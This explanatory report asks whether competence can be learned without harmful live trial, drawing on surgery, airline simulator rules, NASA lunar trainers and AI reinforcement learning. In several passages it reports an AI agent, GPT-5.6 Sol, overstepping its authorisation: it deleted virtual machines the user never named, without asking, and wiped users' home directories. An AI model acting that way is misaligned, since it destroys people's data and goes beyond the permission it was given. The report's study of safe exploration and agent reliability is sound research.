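# Can competence be acquired without harmful real-world trial and error?

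## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Learning by trial and error means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting the next attempt. For most skills the early errors do little harm, but they can do serious harm when the learner practises on a live case, meaning a real patient, flight, machine or computer system on which a mistake has real effects. A novice surgeon can injure a patient, a novice pilot can crash, and a software agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by issuing commands) can permanently erase data. Medical educators, aviation psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers have all asked how much of a skill a learner can acquire without making such harmful errors.

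Gallbladder removal is one of the first operations that surgeons perform in training, according to *Educational Scoring System in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. In the usual keyhole version, laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the surgeon works through small cuts while watching a screen. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct, without damaging the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. When the keyhole method spread in the early 1990s, most surgeons learned it on courses of one to three days without structured supervision, then returned to independent practice. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a review, reports that bile duct injuries rose from under 0.2% of operations before the change to between 0.5% and 1.5% after it, mainly because surgeons mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct.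 Many of them had done the open operation for years and knew the anatomy, but they did not know how to recognize it from below, on a flat picture, without being able to feel it. A trainee removing a gallbladder for the first time needs to know this too, as well as how much doubt is a reason to stop and call someone.

Another example is an agent's first command on a live computer system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its account of safety testing for a family of models released in July 2026, describes an episode from internal use. A user had authorised the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a larger computer). The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged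 that some unsaved work might be lost. The commands were easy, but the agent also needed to know whose machines these were and whether anything on them existed nowhere else, and to treat a missing name as a reason to ask. In September OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in tests, so the episode illustrates a kind of error but does not show how common it is now.

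### Competence

Competence here means reliable performance on live cases, including rare ones. For example, recent large series of laparoscopic gallbladder removals put the rate of bile duct injury at 0.08 to 0.3%, according to *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. If every operation carried that risk independently, a surgeon who did 100 of them would have a 74 to 92% chance of never causing the injury. A clean record over 100 cases is therefore weak evidence that a surgeon can avoid it. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn to avoid the injury, which is what matters most in this operation, because most learners would never cause one to learn from.

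A learning curve plots performance against the number of cases done, which shows how long it can take to become competent. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) uses claims from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to follow surgeons who took up robot-assisted gallbladder removal between 2010 and 2019. It estimates that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic cases to bring bile duct injuries down to the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery. Of the 4,443 surgeons in the data, 87% did fewer than ten. The injury rate is the right benchmark for competence because it counts harm to real patients, but the data therefore include injuries that patients suffered while surgeons were learning.

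Complication rates can fall for reasons other than practice. *Complications After Laparoscopic and Conventional Cholecystectomy* reports one hospital's early series of keyhole operations, in which the complication rate was 13.3% over the first 30 operations, 7.5% over the next 40 and 2% from the 71st to the 800th. The hospital had also restricted the procedure to a small group of experienced surgeons, so practice explains only part of the drop.

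An accurate average score can hide a lack of competence. Suppose two software agents each succeed on half their attempts. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other solves each task on half its attempts. Their accuracy is identical, but a user can predict only the first agent's result on a given task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0. When they applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

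They calculate safety as 1 minus the product of two numbers, the probability that the agent breaks a constraint and the expected severity when it does. They keep this score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise score well overall. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for agents to have mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones.

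A good simulator score is different again. A simulator is any substitute for the real case on which mistakes do no harm, from a box of surgical instruments to a computer model. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested whether it could finish a task in a mock workspace without overwriting a user's changes and data, which testers had planted there. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for leaving the planted material alone, and 0.44 for doing that and also getting the task right. After release, the model deleted real users' files in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases. The Decoder reported that this happened when users gave it full access to their computers without a sandbox, the barrier that confines a program to a limited area. The model tried to overwrite a variable that holds the location of a directory, and wiped the user's whole home directory. Nobody could have worked out from the 0.83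 how often that accident would happen. The test tasks were much harder than ordinary use, which probably made the model look worse than it was, and a mistake that would only have lowered the test score did far more harm in ordinary use.

### Feedback and harm

People often say that a learner "needs real experience", and the phrase covers three things that can come apart.

- **Feedback from the world** is information about how the world responds to actions, whoever takes them. A trainee gets it by reading about duct injuries or watching a colleague operate.
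- **Feedback on one's own actions** is information about what followed from the learner's own choices, such as a knot that slipped because the trainee tied it badly.
- **Harm** is damage to a person or to something a person values.

A coding agent can receive both kinds of feedback without doing harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes the training of Codex, an agent that writes software, on real-world coding tasks in which it runs tests repeatedly until they pass. In use, each copy of the agent works in its own container, a sealed-off portion of a computer, with no internet access. If a function the agent writes there fails a test, the agent can learn about how the code behaves and about its own attempt without harming anyone.

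Harm can also occur without feedback. If an agent deletes files and its session ends before the owner notices, the agent learns nothing from deleting them. So although people sometimes justify harm as a way to learn, it does not always lead to learning.

Error and harm are also distinct. *CASEL* (2026), a proposal for deciding how closely to check an agent's actions before they take effect, compares two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong: a read-only search, which the agent can easily repeat, and an irreversible transfer. A rule based only on uncertainty would treat them alike. Incident reporting makes a similar distinction. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an OECD monitor, classes the deletions as an "incident" because the harm had already happened. The monitor's explanation is machine-written, but the distinction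 is useful because an agent that overwrites planted data in a test makes the same sort of error without causing an incident.

There are four substitutes for unguarded trial on live cases, and each provides a different mix of feedback. Simulators respond to the learner's own actions, but the simulated response may be wrong. Records of past cases show how the world really responded, including to bad decisions, but somebody else made those decisions. In demonstrations, an expert shows the learner how to do the task well. This can spare the learner much fumbling, but it may teach little about how to recover from a mistake the expert would never make. Supervised live practice provides real responses to the learner's own actions, and relies on a supervisor to step in before an error causes harm.

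### Why a learner that explores makes mistakes

Much of the AI side of the question concerns reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. At each step, the agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number its designers define to be higher when things go better. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. For example, a cleaning robot might observe a camera image, move its mop and receive a reward equal to the amount of dirt removed.

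The reward gives information only about the action the agent took. An agent that always repeats what has worked best will never find out whether something untried works better. An agent therefore has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results to learn from them. A common method, epsilon-greedy, picks the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability, epsilon. Suppose epsilon is 5% and one of ten available commands wipes a disk. Over 1,000 steps, the agent will act at random about 50 times and wipe the disk about five times, with no fault in the program. Under another method, R-max, the agent assumes that untried actions will turn out well, so it favours the disk-wiping command until it has tried it.

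Trial and error is tolerable in a video game because the game restarts. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) points out that R-max-style optimism effectively relies on later gains making up for early mistakes. This fails for a catastrophe, an outcome so bad or so irreversible that no later learning can compensate for it. Plaut adds that little work exists on how an agent could learn without ever making an irreparable error, and proves two negative results on the tension between exploration and safety.

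*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the AI safety literature its usual statement of the problem, listing "safe exploration" among five practical research problems. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The problem is how to ensure that exploration does not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Safe exploration already had a sizable literature, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues described it as arguably the most studied of the five. In their wider account of accidents, the problem remains even when the designer has specified the right goal, because the agent does not yet know enough about the world to pursue that goal safely.

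Their wording accepts some harm if the agent learns enough from it. Two years later, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) described a broader problem of "safe learning" in stricter terms, as avoiding fatal mistakes during the learning phase. This report uses a definition closer to the stricter one. Safe exploration is exploration that keeps unacceptable outcomes rare or absent during learning. A surgeon's patients would presumably want a similar standard, since they do not share in the long-term value of the surgeon's education.

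Amodei and colleagues grant that forbidding dangerous actions often works. For example, the designers of a robot helicopter can program it to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. But this requires designers to know every serious failure in advance, and for an agent running a power grid the list may be too long to write. Amodei and colleagues discuss alternatives such as simulation, demonstrations and human oversight, but expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because no simulator captures every complex situation.

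The model that deleted the virtual machines was doing a job, not trying out commands to see what they did, so strictly speaking the deletion was not a failure of safe exploration. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to a mixture of overeagerness and a habit of reading permission too broadly. The episode is still relevant to the larger question because the model, whatever practice it had already had, reached a live system without having learned to stop and ask at that point.

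### Add-on and replacement trials

Evidence about people comes largely from experiments on transfer, the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. Transfer is negative when the practice makes performance worse. An add-on trial gives one group simulator practice on top of the usual live training, while a replacement trial gives one group simulator practice instead of live training. Most of the human evidence, including most trials of simulator-trained surgeons, comes from add-on trials. These can show that simulator practice improves performance when added to live training, but not that it can replace live training.

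*Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, a review by Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), includes examples of both from flight training. In an add-on trial, Rogers and colleagues gave one group of licensed private pilots ten hours of classroom teaching and ten hours on a desktop flight simulator, all on recovering an aircraft from a dangerous orientation. A second group got neither. Both groups then had to recover real aircraft. This kind of comparison can show whether the extra course helps, but not whether it can replace practice in the air, because neither group practised recoveries in the air before the test. It also can't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the classroom teaching, and the researchers later recommended repeating the experiment without the simulator.

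Macchiarella and colleagues ran something closer to a replacement trial. One group of beginners did 45.5% of their private pilot course in a ground training device and the rest in a Cessna, while a control group did the whole course in the Cessna. If the two groups perform equally well, the device has replaced a good part of the flying. But the first group still did more than half of its training in a real aircraft, so equal results would not show that beginners could learn as well using only the device.

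The transfer effectiveness ratio measures how much flight time is saved per hour in a simulator. Neal and colleagues give it as (T_c − T_e) / X_e, where T_c is the flight time the control group needs to reach a set standard, T_e is the flight time the simulator group needs, and X_e is the time that group spent in the simulator. If the control group needs 50 hours and the simulator group needs 44 after 10 hours in the simulator, the ratio is 0.6, so each simulator hour saved 36 minutes of flying. That would be an excellent reason to buy the simulator, but it would not show that a pilot could skip the remaining 44 hours of flying.

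Neal and colleagues found 26 flight studies published since 2004. Of these, 16 were "quasi-transfer" studies, in which the final test takes place in a simulator standing in for the aircraft. By the definition above, these studies measure simulator scores rather than competence.

The question has three competing answers. The first is that good enough simulators and records can replace trial and error on live cases, so a learner can be competent before handling a real one. The second is that some skills form only when the consequences are real, so a learner protected from those consequences will lack those skills when they are needed. The third is that live practice is necessary but need not cause harm, provided a supervisor can see an error developing and stop it in time.

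## The case that simulation can replace live trial

People who think simulators can replace live trial agree that a learner has to act and see what happens. They claim the learner can make the early errors in a simulator instead of on a real patient or in a real aircraft.

One argument for simulation is that it lets people practise rare events. Suppose a certain kind of engine failure happens once in 50,000 flights, and a pilot makes 15,000 flights in a career. About 74% of pilots will retire without meeting it, and the rest will probably first meet it with passengers on board. In a simulator, an instructor can produce the failure several times in an afternoon. No instructor will deliberately create the worst conditions in a real aircraft. *Advanced Simulation* (1980), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that let airlines move much more of their training into simulators, gives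 wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and a tyre bursting on landing as examples of situations that are impossible or unsafe to practise in the air. The FAA had also reviewed accident statistics and concluded that crews mostly crashed because they failed to deal with an abnormal situation, not because they could not fly a particular manoeuvre. Training in real aircraft consisted of standard manoeuvres and avoided unsafe situations.

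A simulator also lets learners practise until they meet a standard. In an operating theatre, trainees get whatever cases come in while they are there, and some will need more practice than those cases provide. For *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues had four experienced keyhole surgeons do an exercise on a virtual reality trainer and used their average scores as the target. Trainees practised the exercise until they matched those scores with both hands on two consecutive attempts, so one lucky run was not enough. Some needed three sessions and others eight. Some roboticists train machines entirely in simulation for a similar reason, since a machine can repeat a task there as often as necessary without breaking anything.

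The moral part of the argument is that somebody is harmed whenever a skill is learned by live trial. Let h(n) be the chance that a surgeon's nth patient suffers a complication, and h* the level at which that chance settles once the surgeon has learned. The number of complications due to learning is then the sum of h(n) − h* over the early cases. For the hospital series of early keyhole operations described above, where the rate settled at 2%, this gives 30 × (0.133 − 0.02) + 40 × (0.075 − 0.02), or about 5.6 extra complications. The true number was probably lower, since practice explains only part of the drop in the rate. If we accept the estimate anyway, simulator practice worth the first 30 operations would spare patients about 3.4 of these complications, and it would have to be worth all 70 to spare them all 5.6.

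Seymour and colleagues expected something close to the second case. After an add-on trial in which simulator-trained residents made fewer errors in real gallbladder removals, they wrote that surgical educators would soon be able to "train out" the learning curve for technical skills on simulators instead of patients. Trainees could practise whenever they chose, the simulator would log their progress, and they would need much less of a supervising surgeon's time.

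The claim covers technical skills only. Seymour and colleagues stressed that a surgeon must also learn to recognise anatomy, make decisions and plan alternatives. When Seymour presented the work, a surgeon asked whether the method could teach judgement, such as when to convert from keyhole to open surgery. Seymour replied that simulators could teach judgement but that this one was not designed to. Its exercise has the trainee position a sphere inside a cube and apply a virtual instrument to it, with no ducts to tell apart. Since bile duct injuries come mainly from mistaking one duct for another, a trainee could complete the technical learning curve on this machine and still risk causing one. A general case for replacing live trial therefore needs simulators that teach recognition and judgement as well as instrument handling.

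### Training flights that crashed

Seymour and colleagues took flight simulation as their model. There is a further argument for simulation in aviation that surgery lacks, because practising emergencies in a real aircraft can itself kill people.

Shortly after midnight on 30 March 1967, a Delta Air Lines DC-8 took off from New Orleans without passengers so that a captain new to the type could practise landing with two of its four engines out. The crew simulated the failure by holding back power on one side. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Delta Air Lines, Inc., DC-8, N802E, Kenner, Louisiana, March 30, 1967* (1967), the instructor lowered the landing flaps too early, which added drag. The trainee did not allow for the drag and raised the nose to slow the descent, when the aircraft needed more power. The speed fell to about 136 knots, below the 155 that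 Delta's manual set as the minimum until a landing was assured. The crew then added power on the right-hand engines. With power on one side only, an aircraft swings towards the other side, and at low speed the rudder may be too weak to hold it straight. The DC-8 swung left, rolled steeply and crashed into houses and a motel, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground.

The trainee had 16,929 flying hours, but only 15 in the DC-8. The instructor had more than 19,000 hours and a second set of controls, but did not take over in time. The NTSB attributed this partly to the instructor's confidence in a colleague of nearly equal standing. It also found that the trainee was tired after two days of ground school and night flights with little rest. In a simulator, the same errors would have ended the exercise and the crew could have tried again.

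Ordinary training flights could be fatal too. The NTSB's *Delta Air Lines, Inc., Greater Southwest International Airport, Fort Worth, Texas* (1973) describes a Delta DC-9 that crashed in May 1972 when its crew abandoned a landing and tried to climb away. Three pilots and an FAA inspector died. By the FAA's count, US airlines had 67 training accidents between 1962 and 1980, six of them fatal. The FAA did not report the total training hours or how many of the accidents happened during simulated emergencies, so the count does not give the risk of any one exercise. Still, people died in live practice, and supporters of simulators could weigh those deaths against any loss in the quality of training.

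### The Advanced Simulation Plan

The FAA began moving airline training out of aircraft in 1954, when it let airlines use a simulator for all but four of the manoeuvres in a proficiency check. Early simulators did not show the view outside the cockpit. After manufacturers added this view, the FAA relaxed its rules again in 1973, and the flight training needed for an airline transport pilot certificate fell to about an hour and a half in the aircraft. Pilots still needed that time to learn to land and to get used to the feel of the controls.

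The 1980 rule, the Advanced Simulation Plan, made it possible to remove even that. It had three phases, each of which allowed more simulator training but required a better simulator. Phase I covered landing practice for pilots who were already qualified. In Phase II, experienced pilots could move to a similar aircraft, or from co-pilot to captain, with all their training and testing in the simulator. The simulator had to reproduce icy and patchy runways, burst tyres and wind shear, and respond to the controls within 150 milliseconds of when the real aircraft would. It also had to make the sound of a crash if the pilot landed too hard. Phase III moved nearly everything else into the simulator, including the initial training of less experienced pilots. The training and testing left in the aircraft were mainly supervised airline flying and a final check during normal airline service.

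Of the 28 people and organisations that commented on the proposal in time, 24 strongly favoured it. One objection was that pilots become complacent in a simulator because they know it cannot crash. The FAA replied that almost the opposite was true, because an instructor in a real aircraft never lets a mistake go far, whereas a simulator lets the mistake continue to a simulated crash and leaves no doubt about who caused it. The FAA thought that self-esteem and the presence of an employer or inspector could put more pressure on a pilot than flying does. It gave no measurements to support this.

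A late commenter objected that no one had shown the plan would not reduce safety. The FAA cited two of its own operational studies, which it said had helped show that simpler simulators were good enough for the kinds of training in Phase II. It also cited the astronauts who landed on the Moon in a craft they had never flown before. But those astronauts were highly experienced pilots, so their landings are evidence about learning a new craft, not about learning to fly.

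The airlines also had a financial reason to adopt the plan. The FAA estimated that full use of it would save them over $92 million a year in fuel and operating costs, so their adoption of it is weak evidence that simulators trained pilots as well as aircraft did. Adoption was wide, and the FAA reported in the Federal Register (2006) that most major airlines were doing most or all of their training and checking in simulators.

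### Zero flight time training

The clearest product of this approach is the zero flight time type rating. A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly a particular model of airliner. The traditional course ends with take-offs and landings in the real aircraft, flown without passengers. On a zero flight time course, the pilot does all the training and passes the test in a simulator. The pilot then handles the real aircraft for the first time on a commercial flight, according to *Approval for Zero Flight Time Training* (2015), a circular from the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore.

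Under European Union rules as of 2026, the flying experience a pilot must already have depends on the quality of the simulator. The two highest traditional grades, C and D, grew out of Phases II and III of the American plan. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), most of which applies from April 2028, will rate simulators on 14 features and shows how the old grades compare. A level D simulator reproduces the specific aircraft type in all 14. A level C simulator does so in 11 and is only representative in the other three, which are sound, vibration and the view outside.

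A pilot taking a course that uses a level C simulator must already have 1,500 hours or 250 flights on airliners or other large multi-pilot aircraft. A level D simulator lowers this to 500 hours or 100 flights. (Co-pilots who only relieve the crew during cruise must meet the requirement in hours rather than flights, and need 750 with level D.) A pilot changing between propeller and jet aircraft also needs extra simulator training. In effect, the better simulator replaces up to 1,000 hours of earlier live flying, but no simulator eliminates the requirement.

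*ORO.FC.220 Operator conversion training and checking*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) version of a European rule, requires the pilot to make six more take-offs and landings in a simulator within 21 days of the test, with an instructor in the other pilot's seat. Supervised airline flying must normally begin within the same period, and an instructor must again sit in the other seat for the first four take-offs and landings in the real aircraft. The pilot then continues under supervision until a final line check. The airline sets the minimum amount of supervised flying based partly on the pilot's earlier experience, as the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.220 Operator conversion training and checking* advises.

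Singapore's version is stricter about delays. If the pilot's first airline flight comes more than 21 days after the special simulator landings, or something interrupts the first four real landings, the pilot must repeat the simulator session. One reason the CAAS gives for such caution is that no simulator yet reproduces an aircraft's handling perfectly, and pilots can tell the difference.

The American rule is in the eCFR's *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A pilot can take the whole practical test for a jet type rating in a simulator of level C or higher by meeting any one of five conditions:

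- an unrestricted type rating on another jet of the same class
- 1,000 hours in two different jets of that class
- an appointment by the US armed forces as pilot in command of such a jet
- 500 hours in the same type of aircraft
- 2,000 hours in total, including 500 in turbine-powered aircraft of that class.

A pilot who meets none of them can either perform a take-off, an instrument approach, a missed approach and a landing in the real aircraft as part of the test, or accept a restricted rating. The restricted rating bars the pilot from commanding that type until he or she has flown it for 25 hours, performing the captain's duties while a qualified captain watches.

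### Experienced pilots and novices

An obvious objection is that the name is misleading. These pilots have already flown for hundreds or thousands of hours, and they finish their training in a real aircraft beside an instructor. They learned how to judge a crosswind and when to abandon an approach on live flights. On this view, the simulator only completes a competence they gained in real aircraft.

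Supporters can reply that the last piece matters, because a pilot's first errors on a new type can be fatal. The trainee at New Orleans had nearly 17,000 hours of experience and still misjudged the drag of the DC-8's landing flaps. On a zero flight time course, a pilot makes that kind of mistake in the simulator, probably several times. The instructor on the first airline flights is there to correct any errors that remain.

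The reply succeeds for the stage the course replaces, in which an experienced pilot learns a new aircraft. Even there, the rules show only that regulators consider the risk acceptable, not how pilots who trained this way compare with similar pilots who first flew the aircraft empty. An instructor also sits beside the pilot for the first real landings, so a good safety record would be partly due to the instructor, not just the simulator.

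We can't infer from zero flight time courses how a person who had never flown would perform after training only in a simulator, because the rules keep novices out of these courses. Before training for a first multi-pilot airliner, a European pilot normally needs an instrument rating and at least 70 hours in command of an aeroplane. (Students on a separate course for the multi-crew pilot licence follow different rules.) The pilot must usually also have completed a course on recovering from dangerous flight attitudes, including three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane. The European Union accepts simulators for the later, airliner-specific part of this training, but not for those three hours. Phase III of the FAA's 1980 plan let less experienced pilots do nearly all their airliner training in a simulator, but they still needed 1,500 hours of flight time for an airline transport pilot certificate.

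## The case that some skills need real consequences

Rules that let pilots learn a new airliner entirely in a simulator still require them to have done a good deal of real flying first. People who think some skills need real consequences would say the regulators are right, because real flying teaches things a simulator can't. Their three main arguments are that a simulator contains only what its builders already knew, that people behave differently when nothing is at stake, and that learning from human knowledge can't take a learner beyond that knowledge.

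### What the builders leave out

A simulator calculates what happens next from rules that people wrote or fitted to measurements. Airliner simulators that reproduce a stall, for example, rely on data from real flights. If the builders got a rule wrong, or didn't realise they needed one, a learner can practise for years without finding out, and the wrong response will come to feel natural.

In the 1960s, NASA found that simulators had misled it about how pilots would want to fly the Lunar Landing Research Vehicle, an open frame around a downward-pointing jet engine, built to study how to land on the Moon. The pilot could lock the engine so that it tilted with the frame, or free it so that it always pushed straight up. According to NASA's *Unconventional, Contrary, and Ugly*, a history of the vehicle, studies on ground simulators suggested that the vehicle would be extremely sensitive to small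 tilts with the engine locked. Pilots in the simulators preferred the free engine, so the team began flight tests that way. In the air, the pilots found no such difference between the two modes and much preferred the locked engine. Real flight gave them motion and other cues that the stationary simulators lacked.

The planners also wrongly assumed that any emergency would start with engine failure. They originally fitted a parachute and extra rockets to bring the whole vehicle down safely, but later removed them to save weight. Three of the vehicles crashed, each with its engine still running, after the pilot lost control of its tilt close to the ground. NASA thinks all three pilots would very likely have died if they had relied on the original system. A simulator built by the same planners would presumably have trained pilots for engine failures.

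A simulator can hold more than its builders knew, because they can know the rules without knowing everything that follows from them. The program AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess, and by playing against itself it found strategies that were new to human players. The argument that a simulator holds only what its builders knew is strongest where nobody has the full rules, as with the weather or a patient's anatomy.

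### When nothing is at stake

Suppose a pilot on an unsteady approach can either abandon it, which adds five minutes to the flight, or carry on and risk a crash. In a simulator, a crash might waste ten minutes while the instructor resets the machine, so a pilot who only wanted to save time should carry on unless the chance of crashing was above 50%. In a real aircraft, even if we treat a crash as no worse than losing a million minutes, the pilot should abandon the approach once the chance exceeds 5 in a million. Few trainees would treat a simulator so cynically, but the example shows how someone could learn to do well in one and pick up a dangerous habit.

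People may also pay attention differently when the consequences are real. A pilot in a training session usually expects something to go wrong, and nobody dies if the response is slow. Asked in a 2001 NASA oral history whether training explained how astronauts kept calm in emergencies, Neil Armstrong said he thought it was mainly experience, especially for test pilots, who have more things go wrong than other pilots. But he was speaking only of people who had survived those problems, and he had no comparison group of people who had faced the same problems in a good simulator.

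The FAA took the opposite view of pressure in simulators, as described above, but neither side offered measurements. An instructor can at least give a simulated crash real consequences by failing the trainee.

The stakes argument is weaker for a reinforcement learning agent. Its designers can set the reward for a simulated crash at minus a million, and the size of that penalty determines how strongly training discourages crashes. They still have to choose the penalty well, and the agent may behave differently if it can distinguish simulation from reality.

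### Silver and Sutton on experience

The best-known statement of the third argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay about AI by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that an AI system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but in important areas it probably can't become much better than them that way. Developers are using up the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that data doesn't contain the theorems and scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet.

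Silver and Sutton argue that an agent will outgrow any fixed program for generating more data. The data has to get harder as the agent gets better, and they think this happens when the agent learns from the results of its own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs.

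Silver and Sutton also argue for "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of acting on a model's answer. Developers often train a model by asking an expert whether its answer looks good. The expert judges before anyone has acted on the answer, so the model can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. People can still provide grounded rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence about the recipe than a cook's opinion from reading it.

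Human data also contains human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these explanations by testing their ideas against the world. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent that can't do this will become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe.

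Silver and Sutton favour having an agent learn a model of the world and practise inside it, but they expect the model to contain errors, which the agent has to correct through further contact with the world. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects their argument to the "Big World Hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton, which holds that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it. If so, an agent will always meet things its model left out and will need to keep learning after its developers release it.

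This is a good argument for feedback on the agent's own actions, but it doesn't follow that those actions must be able to do harm. AlphaProof could submit millions of bad proofs without hurting anyone, and AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind didn't move from simulators, with closed problems and precise rewards, to open-ended problems in the real world. Agents trained on neatly scored tasks still have trouble with ordinary work. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which trains agents without any human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. We should learn something about the value of experience from whether the company succeeds, but little about the need for live environments if its agents learn in simulated ones.

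Silver and Sutton accept that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents which stop reasoning like humans may be harder to understand. They also see three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, and may notice that it is upsetting people and stop. Its developers can correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error. For example, if an agent began turning the world into paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Real experiments also take time, which may slow any attempt by AI to improve itself.

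The second benefit depends on the warning arriving before the damage. That seems reasonable for a fitness assistant whose advice leaves a user tired, but less so for an agent that has just deleted the only copy of a file. The owner's complaint may improve the agent's later behaviour, but it won't bring back the file. Silver and Sutton say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment between an agent's goals and what people want, but they don't say how an agent should explore when a single mistake would be catastrophic.

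### The Lunar Landing Training Vehicle

NASA faced this problem with human learners in the late 1960s. An astronaut would have one chance to land on the Moon, and the most realistic way to practise was dangerous. The practice machine was developed from the research vehicle described above. Its jet engine held up five-sixths of its weight, and the pilot supported the rest with two rockets, as if flying in the Moon's gravity.

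In lower gravity, a craft must tilt further to accelerate sideways at the same rate. A craft that holds its height while tilted at an angle θ accelerates sideways at g × tan θ, where g is the strength of gravity. With one-sixth of the gravity, a pilot has to tilt by about 28 degrees to get the acceleration that a helicopter gets from 5 degrees, and then tilt just as far the other way to stop. Test pilots at first found the large angles uncomfortable, and they had to plan each movement much further ahead than in a helicopter.

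NASA had two ground-based alternatives to the flying trainer. One was a stationary copy of the lander's cockpit with a projected view of the Moon. The other, at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, was a mock-up of the lander hung on cables from a frame 400 feet long. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, the cables prevented the mock-up from moving freely in all directions, and only the flying trainer could accurately simulate the last few hundred feet of the landing.

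On 6 May 1968 Armstrong flew one of the research vehicles, which he had flown about 20 times before. NASA's *Astronaut Armstrong Survives LLRV Crash* reports that it went out of control after about five minutes. Armstrong ejected about 200 feet above the ground and landed unhurt. The vehicle crashed and burned, a loss that an Apollo Explorer chronology puts at $1.5 million.

The investigators found that the vehicle had lost the helium that pushed propellant into its small control rockets. According to the pilot's handbook, the vehicle would fly normally for about six seconds after the low-propellant light came on and stayed on, but the helium had started escaping one second before that. The investigators mainly blamed the design, but they also listed gusty wind, a confusing handbook, a ground crew that hadn't diagnosed the problem, and Armstrong's failure to move a control handle at a critical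 point.

Joseph Algranti, who ran aircraft operations for the astronauts' base in Houston, led one of the investigations. Seven months later, on 8 December 1968, he crashed too. NASA's *50 Years Ago: On The Way to the Moon* describes the flight as the last one needed to certify the new training vehicle before astronauts resumed flying. A sudden change in the wind overwhelmed the controls, and he ejected at 100 feet with less than a second to spare.

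By then the first landing was months away. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, some of the agency's top officials thought the crew could get enough practice on the two ground simulators. The astronauts insisted on the flying trainer. A review board let test flights resume in the spring of 1969, and Armstrong flew the trainer over three days in mid-June, a month before leaving for the Moon.

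The success of the first two landings reopened the dispute. Robert Gilruth, the director of the Houston centre, feared that the trainer would kill somebody. On 12 January 1970 he chaired a review board that considered whether later crews still needed it, and heard from Armstrong and Pete Conrad, who had commanded the second landing. Conrad pointed out that each mission would send a new commander to a harder site, and that NASA was staking the whole programme on "a fellow not making a mistake" the first time he landed. Armstrong compared the trainer to an insurance policy on which NASA had had to pay "excess premiums" a couple of times, meaning the crashes. He thought the agency still needed it.

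Armstrong and Conrad also explained what the trainer had taught them. Armstrong had had trouble finding a clear spot on the Moon and had to keep flying. He said neither ground simulator could reproduce that problem, and that it was hard to reproduce even in the trainer unless the pilot deliberately changed his mind about where to land. A newsgroup user called Stuf4 typed out an unofficial copy of the minutes in 2001, and it matches the passages that NASA's history quotes from the same meeting. In this copy, Conrad says the Langley mock-up could move no more than 25 feet to either side and had never gone faster than about 10 feet per second for him. In the trainer, he says, he had about a minute to stop before the end of a short runway, with no chance to reset and try again.

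Gilruth agreed to keep the trainer, and NASA required each commander and backup commander to make at least 22 flights. On 29 January 1971 an electrical failure destroyed a third vehicle. NASA's *50 Years Ago: One Week Until Apollo 14* reports that the staff pilot, Stuart Present, ejected with minor injuries. The loss left one trainer for the last three missions.

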